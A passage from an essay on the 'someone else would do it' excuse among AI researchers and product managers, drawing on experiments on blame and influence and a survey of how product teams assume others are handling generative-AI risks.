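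The ship always got built, so participants were giving credit, not blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern, but people may be less forgiving when the outcome is a crime. Falk and colleagues quote an interview with Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in concealing losses at the energy company Enron. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him any more than it would excuse a murderer. Surveys of opinion can't settle whether replaceability *ought* to reduce blame.

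The model treats replacements as independent of the person they might replace. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, studied people who affect what others do. In the first of their three experiments, each with 50 participants, five club members voted on a proposal. Participants rated each majority voter's responsibility from 0 to 10. Voters who knew that others could see their vote were rated 8.34, those who didn't know that others could see it were rated 7.90, and those who voted independently were rated 7.57. In a second experiment, with gears that could turn other gears, participants also gave the highest ratings to those with influence.

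In the last experiment, some members advised others before the vote. Advisers received a rating of 8.29, compared with 7.32 for independent voters and 7.14 for the people they had advised. An adviser's rating was higher if everyone followed the advice (8.47) than if nobody did (7.86). The differences are modest and concern club votes rather than harm, but they suggest that observers would be less willing to accept the excuse from a famous professor than from her students. If she persuaded many of them to enter the field, some of the people who could now replace her are there because of her. Habryka made the same objection to Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF.

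### Technology workers who assume that someone else is checking

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who coordinate the staff working on a software product. They interviewed 25 in the United States who used generative AI or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, had done little about the risks because they believed other teams were dealing with them. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

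This sounds like the replacement claim, but the product manager assumes that someone else will prevent the harm, whereas a researcher who uses the replacement claim says that someone else would do it. If others behave badly, the product manager's excuse gets weaker and the researcher's gets stronger.

Suppose five teams can each check a product, and each check independently catches half of all dangerous flaws. If all five check, about 3 flaws in 100 get through, and if one team stops, about 6 do. But a team that assumes it is unnecessary may be the only one still checking, because the other four have already stopped and trusted others to do it. If the last team stops too, the number of flaws that get through rises from 50 in 100 to all 100.

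People in different jobs can also pass responsibility to one another. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Widder and others in which software engineers saw product managers as the decision-makers they had to convince before anyone acted on certain ethical concerns. But the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. An engineer may therefore wait for a product manager who is waiting for senior leaders, while all three assume that a specialist team has already looked into the concern.

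Not all of this inaction comes from excuses. In the survey, 77 per cent said they or their teams were unclear about what "responsibility" meant in practice, and 37 per cent mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee said promotions depended on releasing products. Even so, about 80 per cent had taken at least one precaution, most often to protect private data. Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

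Precautions were more common where employers had made their expectations clear. Respondents with committed leadership had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of taking each precaution, and those whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. The last figure is imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done such testing. Companies with policies may also differ from others in many other ways. Still, this fits the Amsterdam results. A general belief that something is wrong may have little effect until people have good reason to expect their colleagues to act on it.

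These workers also differ from the people who build the most capable models. Only a fifth of the survey's respondents worked in information technology, and many product managers use models that other companies trained. An AI researcher at a frontier lab knows more about the model and has fewer outsiders to rely on, but her lab may have a dedicated safety team, which makes it easier to assume that somebody is checking.

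### From €10 to a research career

Laboratory experiments can show that the excuse influences people, but not how many AI researchers would turn down a job if they thought they were irreplaceable. A researcher may give up a large salary, a visa and work she loves, so she has a much stronger motive to find an excuse than a student who gives up €10. On the other hand, she has months to think, and her friends and colleagues will know what she decided, whereas the participants in Bonn collected their money in sealed envelopes so that nobody could tell what they had chosen.

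The harm in the experiments was also certain, immediate and easy to understand. Killing a mouse benefited only the person who got the money. A researcher who joins a lab may sincerely expect her work to cure diseases. We can't conclude from her taking the job that she has used the excuse, because she may disagree that the work is harmful.

Replacement in the experiments was also unusually complete. If one member of a group in Bonn refused but another agreed, the same eight mice died just as soon. In AI research, a replacement may take three months to arrive, do the work less well or leave another post empty. The experiments therefore tested the replacement claim where it was far more accurate than it usually is in a career. They did not test the worse-replacement claim, because nobody's replacement could do more harm. Falk and colleagues mention a real example of that claim from 2016, when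 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would sell the weapons with fewer scruples.

Participants in the mouse experiment also could not talk, make promises or form a group before they chose. Researchers can do all three, so they have more ways to escape the cycle in which each person does harm because she expects the others to, and less excuse for staying in it.

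A closer test would use real job offers. A lab could truthfully tell some of the researchers it wants to hire how many other qualified people had applied and what would happen to the post if they declined. It could tell the others nothing about this and compare acceptance rates. The lab would have to be willing to lose some of the people it most wanted, including those who learned that no one else qualified had applied.
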